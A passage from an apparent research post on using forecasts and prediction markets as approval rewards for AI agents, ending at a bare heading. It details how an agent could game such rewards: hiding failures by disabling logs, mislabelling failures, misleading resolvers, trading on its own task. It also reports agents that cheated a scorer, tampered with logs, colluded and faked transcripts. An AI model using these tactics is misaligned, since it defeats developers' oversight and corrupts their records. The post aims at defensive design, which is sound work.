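Even a partial leak can make a model look much better at forecasting than it is. Suppose a model would forecast 0.60 without a leak, and the event happens. Its Brier score is 0.16, where lower is better. If a faint memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to 1, the score falls to 0.04. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that moving halfway to the outcome removes three quarters of the error. They also found that the usual check for leaks is unreliable. It compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data end, but models know more about the recent past anyway. Four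 of five leading models showed the pattern taken as a sign of a leak on questions whose answers they couldn't have memorised.

Mantic's result may also be affected by leakage. Its training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025 and its test questions come from the second quarter of 2025, so training may have taught the model something about the test period. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by testing only on forecasts dated after every training question had resolved.

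When the forecaster is an approver, a leak also breaks MONA's rule that approval must not depend on real consequences. If the forecaster's input includes a log written after the tests ran, the forecast can repeat the result, and the agent's reward will depend on that result. The developer should give the forecaster only a snapshot from before the consequences appear. Live testing is also easier for agent actions than for politics, because results may arrive within minutes.

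### From world events to an agent's next step

An approver has to make a conditional forecast: what will happen if the agent takes a particular action. AI systems have been worse at these. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found significantly lower accuracy. Experts at the institute thought AI systems were still behind superforecasters on such questions. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch the result. A developer can test an approver the same way with saved copies of a coding environment.

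The blog also notes that human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. An approver with the same tendency would underrate any action that depends on the agent's later skill, including the first step of a difficult hack.

In other ways, an agent's actions are easier to forecast than world events. An agent may write easy tests thousands of times and get a result each time, whereas elections are rare. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains forecasting agents on live questions as real outcomes arrive. A developer who did the same with an agent's results would keep the forecasts up to date, but these updates would also let the agent learn a hack over several rounds.

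Unlike an election, an agent in training also changes in response to the forecasts, because they set its reward. In a LessWrong post on using chains of short-term forecasts to predict distant events, Arun and Alex warn that these forecasts will probably become much less reliable once developers train a policy to score well on them, partly because the policy might learn to tamper with the measurements. A forecaster's accuracy on the original agent's actions may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on later ones, and the developer should measure accuracy again after each round of training.

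### Prizes that reward something other than accuracy

A developer might recruit forecasters through a tournament, but a prize for first place can remove the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an action has a 70% chance of success, and the best forecast on this one question wins $1,000. If they all say 70%, each expects $100. If one says 71% instead, that forecaster wins outright whenever the action succeeds, and so expects $700. The others then have a reason to go higher. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning, not the accuracy of each forecast.

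*Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (2020) also describes how forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their average score by avoiding uncertain ones. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.21 on the thorough tests and 0.02 on the easy ones, so forecasters are drawn to the hack and leave the honest work unrated. Assigning every question to every forecaster prevents this. The paper also describes how people can climb the rankings by copying the crowd when a scoring system rewards the number of forecasts. Such copying makes a panel look larger than it is.

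Paying forecasters in proportion to their scores, or giving them lottery tickets based on those scores, removes much of the incentive to gamble. A commenter from Metaculus replied that direct payment for accuracy can conflict with gambling laws, and that forecasters probably have little to gain from extreme forecasts in a contest with more than about 20 questions.

Competing forecasters also have a reason to hide what they know, so the post suggests paying the whole group for its joint accuracy. But if one of 25 members sees through the easy tests and tells the rest, the panel's average rises from about 0.66 to 0.98. Competition gives some accidental protection against hacks, and a developer who removes it needs a question that doesn't reward hacks.

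### When the forecaster and the agent share weights

The cheapest forecaster may be a copy of the agent, since the developer already has it and it has the agent's knowledge of the task. A copy has the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so it is likely to make the same mistakes. If the agent mistakes a faulty program for a correct one, the copy may well rate that program highly. The copy may also predict the agent's next steps unusually well, which brings its forecasts closer to those of a perfect simulator and makes pass-through more likely.

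Arun and Alex also suggest that a reward-seeking model could learn to collude with later copies of itself, though they are unsure how serious this is. They think a model can do little by answering the same question repeatedly but could do more if its predictions influence the world, and an approver's predictions directly shape the agent. The closest experimental evidence is Farquhar and colleagues' loan task, where the agent learned to signal nationality to a frozen model from the same family without any agreement between them.

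Continuing to train the same weights to both forecast and act creates another problem, because updates that improve the forecasts also teach the agent which actions score well. The agent then learns about real outcomes by a route other than the approval reward.

A developer can reduce these risks by keeping the forecaster's weights separate and choosing a model from another family, but this doesn't guarantee independent judgement. Mantic found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, from rival companies, made similar predictions, while Grok 4 and Mantic's own trained model added more to a combined forecast. Before relying on a second model, the developer can test both models on programs with known faults and count how often they miss the same fault.

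## How an agent's actions can change the way a question resolves

Even if a developer chooses a question that favours good work and finds forecasters who don't share the agent's blind spots, someone has to decide weeks later whether the answer was yes or no. If the agent can influence that decision, accurate forecasters will factor in its influence, and their forecasts will reward the agent for tampering.

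### Four routes to a yes

Suppose a coding agent has to repair an online shop, and the developer asks forecasters, "Will the error log show fewer than ten failed orders next month?" A sound repair makes a "yes" likely, but the agent could also bring about a "yes" without properly repairing the shop.

| Route | What the agent might do | Why the yes is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the event by unwanted means | Turn away complicated orders | Few orders fail, but the shop loses customers |
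| Altering the source | Stop the log from recording failures | Orders fail and the log doesn't show it |
| Using ambiguous wording | Record failed orders as "delayed" | The log fits the wording but not its purpose |
| Influencing whoever decides | Write a misleading summary for the engineer who resolves the question | The engineer overlooks failures that the log does show |

These routes need different defences. A log that the agent can't alter would stop it from hiding failures, but it wouldn't help with the orders that the agent turns away, because those orders never fail.

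### How tampering pays before the question resolves

A myopically trained agent never sees how the question resolves, but it can still gain from tampering through the forecasts, as it can from easy tests. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a yes at 0.70 if the agent makes an honest repair and at 0.95 if it makes an edit that disables the log. The edit then earns 0.25 more approval than the repair on the day the agent makes it.

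Forecasters can also reward preparation alone. The agent might ask for administrator rights on the log server, which changes nothing by itself. If earlier runs with those rights usually ended with clean logs, forecasters will raise their forecast of clean logs as soon as the agent gets the rights.

The agent's reward therefore depends on how well forecasters expect the tampering to work. A developer who secretly keeps a second copy of the log may catch the agent, but the market price for the action of disabling the first copy will stay at 0.95 until forecasters find out. It is better to tell forecasters about the protections and show them past cases in which someone detected tampering.

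Hiding the question from the agent is of limited help, because the agent still trains on the forecasts and so learns to do whatever raises them.

### Making the event happen

Human prediction markets provide examples of all four routes. In October 2025, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket were betting on which words people would say during an earnings call at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. At the end of the call, the company's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". According to DeFi Rate's *Coinbase CEO Says Earnings-Call Stunt Was 'Fun' After Triggering Prediction Markets*, he told listeners that he had been following the market, and his words settled the bets at once. Traders had staked $80,933 on Kalshi and roughly $4,000 on Polymarket.

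Nobody falsified anything, because Armstrong did say the words. But a market meant to forecast what a company would discuss had changed what its chief executive said. An agent is in a similar position, because it does the work that the question is about. (Whether it should also be able to bet on that work is a separate matter.)

The same problem occurs on a larger scale in five-minute bets on Bitcoin. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studied a Polymarket contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin ended a five-minute window at or above its starting price. Someone who held the contract could buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds and raise its price enough to win the bet.

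After the contract launched in February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the final ten seconds before settlement. The jump was about 3.9 times as large in the few windows where the bet was almost even and a small push could decide it. In those windows, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds. Price movements caused by real news usually don't reverse like this.

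Dai and colleagues then examined the 10% of windows with the most unusual order flow at the end. When that flow ran against a side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. A group of 821 wallets, out of about 243,000, made $8.2 million in the unusual windows and broke even in the rest. Small traders lost $7.6 million.

Heavy selling lowers a price whatever the seller's motive, so the upset bets alone don't prove manipulation. The researchers also identified the suspected manipulators by their profits, which don't show intent. The timing, the reversals and what happened when Polymarket changed the rule are stronger evidence.

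From 14 August 2026, Polymarket settled the contract on the average price over the final 60 seconds instead of the price at a single instant, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the result only a sixth as far. In the 79 days before the change, 921 wallets made $7.4 million in the suspect windows. In the 79 days after it, they made $8,000. Luck may explain some of that drop, because the researchers had selected the wallets for their earlier winnings, but late pushes also stopped deciding outcomes.

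A developer can make a question harder for an agent to influence by avoiding outcomes that depend on a single reading. For example, a shop's failure rate over a month is harder to change than the number of failures on the screen at noon on the last day. Averaging won't help if the agent can influence the rate all month, for instance by turning away difficult orders every day.

### Changing the record

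Polymarket also ran bets on the highest daily temperature in Paris, and took the figure from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. According to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, readings there jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April 2026, and from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes on the evening of 15 April. Both jumps set the day's maximum, and the two markets attracted about $1.4 million in bets. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that users won $14,000 and $20,000 on the two readings.

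France's weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering. The reports don't establish who or what caused the jumps, but Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026), a Greek newspaper article, says that no neighbouring station recorded them. Polymarket later switched to a station at another airport but didn't reverse the payouts.

The station's readings matter more for aviation than for settling bets. The Straits Times quotes a meteorologist who warns that pilots and air traffic controllers rely on them. Developers should consider the same danger before using a shop's working error log to resolve a question, because an agent that learns to falsify the log also deprives the engineers of the information they need to fix the shop.

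In another case, the source was a map of the front line in Ukraine, published by the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington. Polymarket used the map to settle a bet on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad by mid-November 2025. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* describes an edit that showed a false Russian advance just as the bet was resolving. Responsible Statecraft reports that Polymarket paid the winners and that the edit was gone by the next morning. Nasha Niva's *Institute for the Study of War Employee Edited Combat Map* (2025) puts the winnings at $1.3 million, but this figure is uncertain.

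ISW acknowledged the unauthorised edit to its map but didn't mention betting, so the motive is not established. Whatever the motive, the market's rules would have let a bettor profit from such an edit. In a similar market with a deadline of 21 November, listed by the data site Struct, any red shading on a particular intersection counted as capture, even if control was later lost. Under a rule like that, a false entry only has to stay on the map until the person resolving the market sees it.

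### Disputed words and the people who decide

Another Polymarket question asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. In June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket that many news outlets described as a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the market first resolved to "yes", then changed to "no" after nine days and several disputes. Traders had exchanged $242 million on the question.

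More than 57% of that volume came in the last six days, after the market should have closed. Those traders knew what Zelensky had worn and were betting on how other people would interpret the word "suit".

Holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on disputed Polymarket questions, so the decision was theirs. In the final dispute, 93.25% of the voting power supported "no", according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. This lopsided result doesn't mean the answer was obvious. DL News explains that voters cast their ballots in secret and lose money if they end up in the minority. A voter who cares about money should therefore choose the answer they expect most others to choose, even if they believe a different one.

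An agent could exploit an ambiguous question without breaking any rule. If the question about the shop doesn't define a "failed order", the agent can call failures "delays" and leave the engineer to decide whether they count. Forecasters will then predict the engineer's decision. The developer can reduce this risk by asking several people to resolve invented borderline cases before the market opens, and rewriting the question where they disagree. This takes time, and nobody will think of every case.

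A market can resolve wrongly even when the facts seem clear. In March 2025, Polymarket ran a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. The price of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although there was no official agreement (CoinDesk, 2025). Anyone could propose an answer by putting up a $750 bond, and holders of the UMA token voted if someone objected. The market resolved to "yes", and many users suspected that one person with a very large holding had swung the vote. Polymarket refused refunds (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*).

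A price near 100% was an accurate forecast of the payout, even though there was no deal. A developer who used that price as an approval reward would have strongly approved an action that hadn't achieved its purpose.

People may also pressure someone who has no formal part in the decision. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground near Jerusalem. Polymarket users had bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and the rules didn't count intercepted missiles. Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, writes that bettors threatened to kill him if he didn't rewrite the story. He refused. According to Newser's *He Reported on Iran Missile Strike. Then the Threats Came*, someone also offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading him to change it, and Polymarket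 later banned the accounts involved.

An agent is more likely to persuade the resolver than to threaten them. It may write the status reports, test summaries and replies to questions that the resolver reads, and a misleading summary can lead even an honest resolver to the wrong answer. A developer who worries only about the resolver's honesty could miss this risk.

### What AI agents have done to a scorer

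The best-documented attempt by AI agents to interfere with a scorer occurred during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, when agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, in some cases by trying to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt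 to find out how the scorer worked.

The incident shows that agents can study and attack the scoring process, which matters for any question that an automated scorer resolves. But it is not direct evidence about prediction markets, because no forecaster set the agents' reward and no trader had to predict the result. It is also unclear whether forecasters would have foreseen the attack. If none had, the agents would have received no extra approval for the attack's early steps.

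According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake. An auditor who relies on records the agent can write or edit may therefore be checking a false account.

### Voiding the question or resolving it against the agent

When an audit detects tampering, the developer has to decide what happens to the question. Voiding it and refunding the traders leaves the agent's incentive to tamper intact, though it may seem the fairest option.

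In the shop example, an honest repair leads to a yes with probability 0.70. Tampering leads to a yes with probability 0.95 if nobody detects it, and the auditors detect it 60% of the time. If they void the trades in detected cases, traders make or lose money only on the undetected ones, so the price for tampering is 0.95. Tampering still gets more approval than the honest repair, even though the auditors catch most of it.

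If detected tampering makes the question resolve to "no", the price falls to

0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.38

The honest repair now ranks well ahead. With a detection rate of d, the price of tampering is 0.95(1 − d), which falls below 0.70 once d exceeds 1 − 0.70/0.95, or about 26%.

The developer could also resolve a detected case by what really happened in the shop. Suppose the tampering agent leaves the shop in good order 30% of the time.

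| What happens to detected cases | Price of tampering at 60% detection | Detection needed to favour the honest repair |
|---|---|---|
| Void | 0.95 | No rate below 100% is enough |
| Resolve according to the true result | 0.56 | About 38% |
| Resolve to "no" | 0.38 | About 26% |

The question should resolve against the agent if auditors find tampering, and the developer should write this rule into the question before anyone trades. For example, the question could be "Will the log show fewer than ten failed orders, with no tampering found by the auditors?" The price then covers both conditions. If the question instead asks whether the shop will fail, and the developer approves actions that make failure less likely, the question must resolve to "yes" if the auditors find tampering.

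False alarms raise the detection rate the developer needs. If auditors wrongly accuse 10% of honest repairs, the price of an honest repair falls to 0.63, and auditors must catch about 34% of tampering to keep that price above the price of tampering. The agent may also learn to avoid useful actions that merely look suspicious.

An average detection rate can hide a kind of tampering that auditors usually miss. Suppose the auditors catch 95% of crude tampering and 25% of subtle tampering. If the two are equally common, the average is 60%. But forecasters who can tell them apart will give crude tampering a forecast of about 0.05 and subtle tampering about 0.71, just above the forecast for the honest repair. Training would then teach the agent to tamper subtly. The developer should plant examples of each kind, measure how often the auditors catch them, and focus on the kind with the lowest rate.

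### Protecting the source

The most direct protection is to resolve the question from a source that the agent can't access. The shop could send its records to a separate machine, using credentials that the agent doesn't have, and that machine could block any deletions or changes. This requires extra engineering, and the agent may have legitimate reasons to work on the logging system. The separate machine also protects records only after they arrive. If the shop's software reports a failed order as a success, the machine will store the wrong information.

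Several sources give better protection when they fail independently. The shop might compare its error log with the bank's payment records and the customers' complaints. If the agent independently has a 20% chance of corrupting each of three sources, its chance of corrupting at least two is about 10%. In the Paris case, if the question had resolved on the middle reading from three stations, a jump at one of them would have had little effect.

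Several sources used to resolve a question may not be independent of each other. Polymarket settled its Bitcoin contracts on a price drawn from many exchanges. Traders quickly profit from any price difference between exchanges, which keeps the prices close together. As Dai and colleagues point out, moving the price on one large exchange can therefore move the combined price as well. Similarly, an agent with one password to all three of the shop's systems could manipulate all three.

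Comparing two sources protects against a false entry better than naming one as a backup. Struct lists a market on whether Russia would capture all of Myrnohrad. The market named a second map for use if ISW's map became unavailable, so a false entry on ISW's map wouldn't have triggered a check of the second.

More sources also mean more disagreements. If all three must confirm a success, and each misses 5% of real successes, the price of an honest repair falls from 0.70 to about 0.60. People may also disagree about which source should prevail. After Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* describes the resulting dispute over whether a market should follow official information or credible reporting. A developer should rank the sources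 in advance.

The same essay, from an investment firm, proposes that a language model resolve questions. The market's creator would fix the model and its instructions before trading starts, so that nobody could change the rules or bribe the judge. The essay acknowledges that the model could make mistakes or read planted information, but argues that the model only needs to be predictable, because traders can allow for its weaknesses.

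That may be enough for traders, but not for an approver. If forecasters know that the model used as the judge tends to accept well-formatted test reports, they will raise their forecast whenever the agent writes one, and the agent will earn approval by exploiting a known weakness. The model therefore needs to be tested with planted faults in the same way as a human panel.

### Random audits and a waiting period

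A developer who can't audit every case can audit a random sample. Suppose an audit detects 80% of tampering, and detected cases resolve to "no". If the developer audits 5% of cases and resolves the rest from the log, the overall detection rate is only 4%, and tampering is still priced at 0.91. To raise the detection rate above the 26% threshold, the developer would have to audit about a third of all cases. For 5,000 actions, at an invented cost of $200 per audit, this would cost about $330,000.

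A cheaper method uses the fixed lottery described earlier for choosing which actions to score. The developer audits a random 5% of cases and voids the rest. Forecasters then earn money only on audited cases, so the price of tampering falls to 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19, and the price of the honest repair stays at 0.70. The 250 audits cost $50,000.

Voiding works here because the draw doesn't depend on what the agent did, whereas voiding the cases where tampering was detected removes exactly those in which it failed. The draw should happen after the agent has acted, on a system the agent can't reach. As in the earlier lottery, the developer has to multiply the forecasters' payments by 20 to keep the average payment the same.

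Auditing also takes skilled people. Polymarket has a 16-person investigations team, and its system for monitoring election bets produces hundreds of alerts a day, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). Its rival Kalshi blocks campaign staff from betting on elections, but one campaign staffer told NPR that they had got around the block. An AI developer has some advantages over these companies, because it can record everything the agent does and replay a run from a saved copy.

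Finally, the developer can wait before resolving the question. If Polymarket had waited a day before settling the Myrnohrad bet, the false advance would already have disappeared from the map. Institute for the Study of War staff now put a note on the map while they are editing it and another when the day's changes are final, so a market could wait for the second note.

When forecasts serve as approval, training doesn't have to stop while people wait for the question to resolve, because the agent's reward is ready as soon as the forecasts are. But a longer wait delays the forecasters' money, slows their learning from mistakes, and may give the agent more time to interfere. The developer should therefore save a copy of the evidence where the agent can't reach it before starting the waiting period.

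## What happens when the agent can trade

An agent with a trading account can buy shares in its own success. This raises the market price, which the developer uses as the agent's approval reward, even if the agent has done no work. The agent can also make money by betting on an outcome it partly controls and then bringing that outcome about. These two incentives can conflict, because the agent may make more money by betting against its own task and then failing, but those bets would lower the price and therefore its approval reward.

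The agent benefits from a higher price if it trades before the developer reads the price. Under strict myopic training, the trade must also be part of the step that earns the approval, as when the agent proposes an edit and buys shares in its success in one step. Training doesn't credit a separate trade with the edit's approval. But if the developer rates every step by the current price, a separate trade earns the higher price as its own approval.

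Training reinforces betting for money only if the agent's reward includes profit, as it might for an agent that manages a budget. An agent could still bet to fund goals it already has, such as renting computers to run copies of itself.

### How the logarithmic market scoring rule works

A market on a single edit may have so few traders that nobody is there to take the other side of a bet. The developer can solve this with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade. Many such programs use Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. As Chen, Gao and colleagues (2014), in *Market manipulation with outside incentives*, set it out, a trader who moves the probability of success from p to q receives

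b ln(q/p) if the task succeeds, and

b ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it fails.

A negative amount is a loss. The number b sets the size of the payments and is $100 in the examples below. As in the example with the two repairs, the payment is the new forecast's score minus the old one's. The trader can't change the old score, so someone who trades once expects to earn most by moving the price to the probability they believe is correct.

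The developer pays only for the difference between the last forecast and the first, because the payments for the forecasts in between cancel out. The subsidy for a market that opens at 0.50 therefore can't exceed about $69.

The program sells shares that pay $1 each. To raise the price of success from p to q, a trader buys b ln[q(1 − p)/(p(1 − q))] shares in success, at a total cost of b ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]. The same formulas apply to shares in failure, with p and q replaced by 1 − p and 1 − q.

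| | Buying approval | Betting against its own task |
|---|---|---|
| Price of success | From 0.50 to 0.80 | From 0.80 to 0.05 |
| Shares bought | 138.6 in success | 433.1 in failure |
| Cost | $91.6 | $277.3 |
| Result if the task succeeds | Gain of $47.0 | Loss of $277.3 |
| Result if the task fails | Loss of $91.6 | Gain of $155.8 |

### Buying approval

Suppose the true chance of success is 0.50. The agent that pushes the price to 0.80 expects to lose

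0.50 × $91.6 − 0.50 × $47.0 = $22.3

and receives 0.30 more approval for as long as the price stays there. Another trader who knows the true chance can expect to earn the same $22.3 by pushing the price back. A larger subsidy makes the manipulation dearer and the correction more rewarding. With b = $1,000, both amounts rise to $223, but the developer's largest possible loss also rises to $693.

Small price changes are much cheaper. Moving the price from 0.50 to 0.55 costs the agent only about 50 cents on average, and would be enough to overtake a rival action priced at 0.53. Other traders would also earn only about 50 cents for noticing and correcting the mistake.

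The agent may even profit from the purchase that earns it approval, if it can influence the result. The shares cost an average of 66 cents each, so the agent expects to profit once it raises the chance of a recorded success above 66%. If tampering with the error log raises that chance to 95%, the expected loss of $22.3 becomes an expected gain of about $40.

### Betting against its own task

In the second trade, forecasters give the agent's repair an 80% chance of success. The agent buys shares in failure until the price of success shares falls to 0.05, then makes the repair fail and gains $155.8. It could earn slightly more by pushing that price closer to zero, but no trade in this market could earn it more than $160.9.

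If the developer reads the price after the agent bets against itself, the agent's approval drops by 0.75, so an agent trained only on approval would avoid the bet. But if the developer reads the price and leaves the market open, the agent can receive approval of 0.80 first and then bet against itself. The developer should close the market when they read the price, since later trades can't improve the approval for that action.

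### Why trading losses may not deter the agent

The expected loss of $22.3 deters a human trader who cares about money, but not an agent rewarded only for approval, because trading losses don't reduce its reward.

The developer could add the agent's trading profits and losses to its reward. At 0.0135 points per dollar, the expected loss of $22.3 would cancel the extra approval of 0.30. But the profit from the failed repair would then add 2.10 points. Even with approval of only 0.05, the agent would receive 2.15 for betting against its task, compared with 0.80 for doing it.

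Deducting the agent's trading losses from its reward, while ignoring its gains, would remove the reward for deliberate failure. But the deduction would depend on how the question resolved, so the agent would gain from falsifying the record whenever its bet was about to lose. The reward would also depend on a real outcome again, which MONA is designed to prevent. This is a strong reason to keep the agent out of the market that rates it.

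### Traders who decide the outcome

Some people who trade on a project also work on it. Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, model this with two players, Alice and Bob, who each receive a private clue about an item's quality. Alice trades first, and Bob may trade after her. Each then votes 0 or 1, and each share pays the average of the two votes. If Bob hasn't traded, he votes according to his clue. A player who has traded casts whichever vote pays them the most.

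Suppose the market opens at 0.50 and uses the logarithmic rule. If Alice raises the price, she will always vote 1, because a higher average vote makes her bet more profitable. Bob can infer her vote from the price. If Alice has stopped at 0.80 or below, he does best by also voting 1 and moving the price to 1. If she has raised it above 0.80, he earns more by voting 0 and moving the price back to 0.50.

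Alice therefore stops at 0.80 when she is confident that Bob will trade. With b = $100, she earns $47.0 and Bob earns $22.3. They have colluded without exchanging a message, and together they take the developer's whole subsidy. The final price is a perfect forecast of the votes, but it contains no information about Bob's clue and very little about Alice's.

Prices become informative when Bob is likely enough not to trade, because Alice then has to forecast an honest vote that she can't control. But the chance that Bob trades may have to be very small. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives an example with a quadratic scoring rule in which Alice sees a 25% chance that Bob's clue is 0. Her price is informative only if Bob has less than about a 5% chance of trading.

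Even in the informative case, Alice still chooses her vote to suit her bet. Her price reflects the outcome she expects, but she has helped to manipulate that outcome. The market would therefore be accurate but give a misleading approval reward to a developer who wants to know how good the work is.

The model is a worst case in several ways. Both players have equal control over the result, they trade once in a known order, and voting dishonestly takes no extra effort. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, object to the assumption that all of a trader's actions take the same effort. Their model has two traders who can take actions that require effort and affect the outcome. For an AI agent, the difference in effort could make the problem worse, since leaving a bug in place is usually easier than fixing it.

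### Paying people enough not to cause failure

A forecaster can profit from sabotage even without a market. Suppose the agent is the only forecaster and earns $100 × (1 − Brier score). If its task has an 80% chance of success, an honest forecast earns $84 on average. If the agent lowers the chance to 5% and forecasts 5%, it earns $95.25 on average, because the outcome is now easier to predict.

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, identify all the proper scoring rules that avoid this problem. One such rule adds a $100 bonus whenever the task succeeds. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so an honest forecast still pays best. With the bonus, the honest worker expects $164 and the saboteur only $100.25.

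Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the total cost of such payments relative to a mechanism that ignores sabotage grows roughly in proportion to the number of participants. The cost rises because each person who could sabotage the task needs a separate incentive not to, whereas all traders share one subsidy under the logarithmic rule. The developer can save money by keeping people who can affect the work out of the market.

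The bonus still rewards an agent that falsifies the log to show a success.

### What other traders know about the agent

If traders know that the agent wants a high price, they can give its trades less weight. Chen and colleagues study a logarithmic market with two traders, who each have private information and trade once. The first trader also receives an outside payment that rises with the final price. When everyone knows about this payment, the first trader can sometimes still convince the second that the news is good, by making a trade that would be too expensive for someone with bad news.

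Suppose an agent with good news puts its chance of success at 0.80, and one with bad news puts it at 0.30. Each gains $100 if other traders believe the news is good. The market opens at 0.50, and an agent can push the price to one of two levels. The figures show how much less the agent expects to earn from each trade than from an honest one.

| | Push to 0.80 | Push to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with good news | $0 | $14 |
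| Agent with bad news | $58 | $150 |

A price of 0.80 doesn't show that the agent has good news, because an agent with bad news would pay $58 to raise the price that far if it gained $100 by doing so. It wouldn't pay the $150 needed to reach 0.95, so other traders can infer from that price that the agent has good news. They can then move the price back to 0.80. Chen and colleagues compare this to workers getting a costly education to prove their ability to employers.

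This method can fail even when everyone knows about the outside payment, because the model also has equilibria in which the first trader sets the same price whatever the news, and some information is lost. If the second trader isn't sure the payment exists, and the payment is large enough, the first trader can't establish trust. The method also doesn't work for an agent that doesn't care about money, because its spending doesn't prove anything.

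*Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Huang and Shoham, 2014) studies a manipulator who wants the highest possible price and doesn't care about trading losses. If the other trader knows who the manipulator is, they ignore the manipulator's trade. If the other trader suspects nothing, the manipulator pretends to have the best possible news. If the other trader is unsure, the manipulator varies which good news it pretends to have, so that it stays believable.

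A developer who lets the agent trade should publicly label its orders, because the agent has more influence over the price when other traders can't tell which orders are its own.

### Why the experiments disagree

Early experiments suggested that price manipulation was a minor problem. In laboratory markets run by Hanson, Oprea and Porter in 2006, half the traders in some sessions received extra money for higher prices. They tried to push prices up, but the other traders sold at lower prices, and the manipulation didn't make the market less accurate. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, explain how a manipulator can in theory improve accuracy. Greater uncertainty about the manipulator's target price can make accurate information more profitable, so more traders look for it.

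In those laboratory markets, traders knew that manipulators were present and which way they would push prices. The manipulators also bore their own trading losses. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) removed that last restraint in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*. Their manipulators knew the right answer, had plenty of money and earned more when observers of the market invested wrongly. They could destroy the market's ability to inform observers, although unaccepted offers remained informative.

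Deck and colleagues deliberately favoured the manipulators and ran only one session of each kind, so the result shows what can happen but not how often. But an agent trained only on approval is much like their manipulators. It gains from the price, has nothing at stake in its trading losses, and may know more than anyone else about its own work.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran the largest field test, reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*. They randomly assigned 817 markets on the platform Manifold to three groups. They raised prices by 5 percentage points in one group, lowered them by 5 points in another, and left the third alone. The price gap between the first two groups shrank slowly.

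| Time after the trade | Gap in average price |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Manifold used play money that traders could convert into donations to charity. The researchers therefore repeated the test on 110 markets where users could exchange the currency for dollars, pushing prices by 4 points. Prices again moved part of the way back over about a week, and the effect remained visible. The researchers' average trade cost less than $16.

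A trader who sees a price rise may think that someone has learned something and raise their own estimate. This helps the effect of a manipulative trade last, especially if the price change is small enough to be plausible. Traders in the laboratory had their own clues and good reason to distrust high prices, whereas traders on Manifold hadn't been told to expect random trades, and many of the questions there would take months to resolve. Unlike most studies of historical manipulation, Rasooly and Rozzi's also had a control group, which showed how prices would have moved without the random trades.

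After a week, prices had reversed 47% of the push in markets whose question was also on Metaculus, and 23% in the others. They had reversed 33% in markets with more traders and 17% in markets with fewer. The researchers didn't assign these features at random, so other differences between the markets may explain part of the gaps.

A market on one edit to a program would have most of the features that make manipulation easy: few traders, no second market to compare it with, and little profit for anyone who corrects a small error in the price. The field experiment is therefore a better guide to such a market than the early laboratory results.

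Suspicion of manipulation can also do harm, even when no one manipulates the market. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which suspicion alone led managers to distrust market prices and choose worse policies. A developer who lets the agent trade may have to give less weight to every price, including those the agent hasn't manipulated.

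### Collusion and insider trading in existing markets

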